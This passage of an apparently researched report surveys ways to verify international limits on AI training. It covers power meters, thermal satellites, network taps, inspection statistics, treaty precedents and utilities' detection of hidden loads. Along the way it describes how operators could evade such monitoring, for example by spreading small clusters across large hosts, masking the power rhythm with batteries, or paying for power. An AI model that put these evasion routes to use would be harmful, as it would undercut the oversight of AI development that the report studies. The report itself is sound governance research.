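Even a confirmed mismatch doesn't prove intent. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, points out that the cause could be cheating, a faulty judgment by the evaluation software or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. Operators have little to fear if they can blame every anomaly on a malfunction, but the agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every bug as a violation. Cankaya cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction as a warning against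 escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

Cankaya therefore wants both sides to test the system for typical false positives before they rely on it. He also wants them to agree in advance on a series of increasingly revealing disclosures that ends in a finding of either technical error or malice. The draft does not specify these disclosures.

Cankaya's design includes one check that an operator can clearly fail. Network taps record a hash of the data passing through them, a short string that practically no other data would produce. The operator keeps the data, and the verifier later asks for random pieces of it. An operator who can't produce data that matches the hash has failed the check. Power readings are less conclusive, because an unusual power trace can always have an innocent cause.

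### How many inspections would deter a cheat

Parshall calculates how many inspections it would take to catch a run spread over many small hidden clusters in the United States. Each cluster has 16 H100s and sits behind the meter of a business that uses at least five times as much power. About 235,000 sites are large enough to serve as hosts. If k of N possible hosts contain a cluster, the number of random inspections needed for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one is approximately

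n = N(1 − 0.05^(1/k)).

A run of 10^26 FLOP that must finish within two years needs about 131 clusters, which makes n about 5,300, or 2,650 inspections a year. For comparison, the American workplace safety agency, OSHA, carries out about 30,000 a year. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs only 13 clusters, so finding it would take about 24,000 inspections a year. If the cheat hides the clusters only in very large hosts, the two estimates rise to about 6,700 and 40,000 inspections a year. These estimates assume that inspectors never overlook a cluster at a site they visit.

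The number of inspections, n, is proportional to the number of possible hosts, N, so power data that rule out half of the hosts also halve the inspections. This use of power readings is more modest than proving a violation, and mistakes matter less. Inspectors also need legal access. Parshall notes that American search-and-seizure law protects businesses less than homes, so officials could use administrative warrants.

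The 95 per cent target is a political choice. In Parshall's model, a rational operator cheats if

P(caught) < gain / (gain + penalty).

If a secret frontier model is worth nine times the penalty, the verifier has to catch 90 per cent of cheats to deter them. An operator is caught only when investigators prove the violation. If a detector flags 87 per cent of disguised runs and investigators can prove 60 per cent of those cases, the operator's risk of being caught is only 52 per cent. That deters cheating only if the gain is at most slightly larger than the penalty.

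### Where the main proposals disagree

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues analyse which agreements states could verify under pessimistic assumptions, such as efficient training across many small sites. The table compares their proposal with three others.

| Proposal | Role of power and heat | Main evidence | What the two sides must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
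| Baker and colleagues | Power sensors check that declared work explains the chips' use; satellite and infrared images are a supplement | Six largely independent layers, including chip features, network taps and whistleblowers | Sensors that both sides have vetted, and jointly secured computers |
| Scher and Thiergart | Power is probably a poor way to classify work unless inspectors temporarily see the code | Chip tracking and physical inspections | Inspectors, and a shared data centre for re-running work |
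| Harack and colleagues | Power data can reveal undeclared sites but very little about the computation | Tamper-evident records of the computation | A neutral data centre that both sides build and guard |
| Cankaya | Totals, such as the share of compute used for training, are too coarse | Network taps and re-running of random samples | Simple optical parts; each side uses its own computers |

None of the proposals would base a finding on power or heat alone. The three older ones predate Kimpson and colleagues' simulation of their tracker, which makes it more plausible that a meter could tell training from inference. But Baker and colleagues had a different objection, which still stands. Most of the rules they consider concern particular models and uses, such as a ban on deploying a model before it passes a safety test, and a verifier who knows only that a site is training can't tell whether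 it is following such a rule.

The proposals differ most on whether rivals can share a computer. Harack and colleagues rely on a neutral data centre that runs tests on secret data without either side seeing it. Scher and Thiergart call shared computing infrastructure a "tall order". Cankaya would give up on developing chips that both sides trust, because nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades on the problem and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. In Cankaya's design, each side repeats the check on its own machine, and nothing leaves the building unless the results agree. This design would suit a power meter well, because the measuring part is simple enough for both sides to inspect and each can run the detection software itself.

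Estimates of how soon these methods could work also differ. Harack and colleagues think that states can't verify rules on data-centre computing today but could within a few years of serious effort. Cankaya aims for equipment that states could deploy within weeks or months, for less than a tenth of the cost of the hardware it monitors. Scher and Thiergart expect most methods to need years of research.

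Scher, Abecassis and colleagues draw the strictest conclusion in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Chip owners could probably bypass today's remote monitoring, so the draft treaty would require either continuous monitoring on site or switching the chips off until the monitoring technology matures. The treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher, Thiergart and Cankaya also wrote their proposals.

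### Who owns the meter and who sees the readings

A domestic regulator could probably use the electricity company's meters. Parshall assumes a country in which the authorities can trust measurements from the grid and from customers. Under a treaty between rivals, the suspected state may own the electricity company, so the verifier would want to supply the meter.

The operator then has to host a foreign device. The safeguards that Baker and colleagues propose for sensors beside the chips, including sample inspections and tamper-evident enclosures, would also work for a meter. They also suggest using cameras to detect tampering and reading logs on site under the owner's supervision, a practice borrowed from nuclear inspections.

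The two sides also have to agree on how to treat missing readings, since an operator could deliberately cut power to the meter, but real meters also fail. Cankaya addresses a similar problem with evaluation equipment, where the verifier could trigger faults on purpose to leak information one bit at a time. Cankaya proposes an agreed maximum number of faults, beyond which an investigation begins. The same rule could work for gaps in a meter's record.

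Power readings taken at short intervals reveal more than a monthly bill, including when training runs start, stop and crash. They also show the length of each iteration, which competitors could use to infer something about the model and the network. At a military site, a sudden rise in inference might reveal preparations for an operation. Harack and colleagues advise states to keep AI facilities away from other sensitive equipment, so that inspectors can visit the facilities without seeing the equipment. Scher and colleagues consider less intrusive monitoring for sensitive clusters, but warn that other parties may see this as unfair.

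The readings may not have to leave the building. A meter that takes 20 two-byte readings a second produces about 3.5 megabytes a day. It could send the verifier only a hash of each day's record, while the operator stores the record itself. In a dispute, the operator would have to produce readings that match the hash, so it could not edit them afterwards without detection. A computer on site could run the detector and report only whether it raised an alarm. A network tap needs much stronger protection, because the data it captures include customers' requests and business secrets.

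Grid data raise the same concern on a national scale. Harack and colleagues suggest that a secure computer could compare a state's secret map of its power grid with a rival's secret estimates and report only whether the two are consistent. But the rival could choose its estimates so that each answer reveals another piece of the map, and the state could learn how much the rival already knew.

### Agreed rules for observation from outside

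Satellite monitoring requires the parties to agree not to obstruct each other's view. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 set the pattern for such agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to verify the treaty by its own national technical means, not to interfere with the other's, and not to use deliberate concealment that would impede verification. The ban on concealment did not require either country to change its existing construction practices. The New START treaty of 2010, which expired in February 2026, contained similar promises.

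Some treaties went further and required active help. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, either side could ask the other, up to six times a year, to open the roofs at a base for certain long-range mobile missiles and display the missiles for satellites to photograph. The host had six hours to comply. An AI treaty could test an operator's explanation in a similar way. If the operator attributed the heat from a hall to a permitted job, the verifier could ask it to pause the job before a thermal satellite passed over.

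The START treaty of 1991 had a rule even closer to passive detection of training. Missiles on test flights broadcast measurements by radio, and each side learned about the other's missiles by listening. With limited exceptions, the treaty banned encrypting or jamming these broadcasts. The equivalent for AI would be a ban on hiding the rhythm of training's power draw from the verifier's meter. A general ban on "deliberate concealment" might not achieve this, because an operator could say it installed its batteries to satisfy the grid company. A clearer rule would allow the batteries but require a meter between them and the chips.

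The old promises protected only methods consistent with international law. That covers a satellite, but probably not a sensor that a foreign agent has hidden beside a power line. An AI treaty would also have to specify whether it protects commercial satellites such as SatVu's, since a verifier might buy thermal images from their operators.

### Use by governments so far

As of December 2026, no government or international agreement appears to have publicly adopted power or heat sensing to check limits on AI training. The legal thresholds in Europe, California and New York rely mainly on developers to calculate their own training compute. Intelligence agencies may well watch data centres from space, but they don't publish such work.

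Electricity companies and police already use power data to find other hidden loads. Parshall describes how Sacramento's utility gave police lists of customers who used more than 3.8 kW on average, to help find cannabis growers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has sued over the practice. In Washington State, the Chelan County utility found unauthorised cryptocurrency mines in homes by looking for sustained rises in consumption.

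In Parshall's largest example, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 GWh of electricity a year by the early 2010s. The utility, BC Hydro, used about 9,000 devices to compare the power entering each part of its network with the total on its customers' meters, and estimated where the missing power was going. Parshall puts the typical grower's load at 20 to 40 kW, about the same as a cluster of 16 H100s. BC Hydro eventually reduced the theft by more than 80 per cent. But its method looked for stolen electricity, so an AI developer could avoid this kind of detection by paying for its power.
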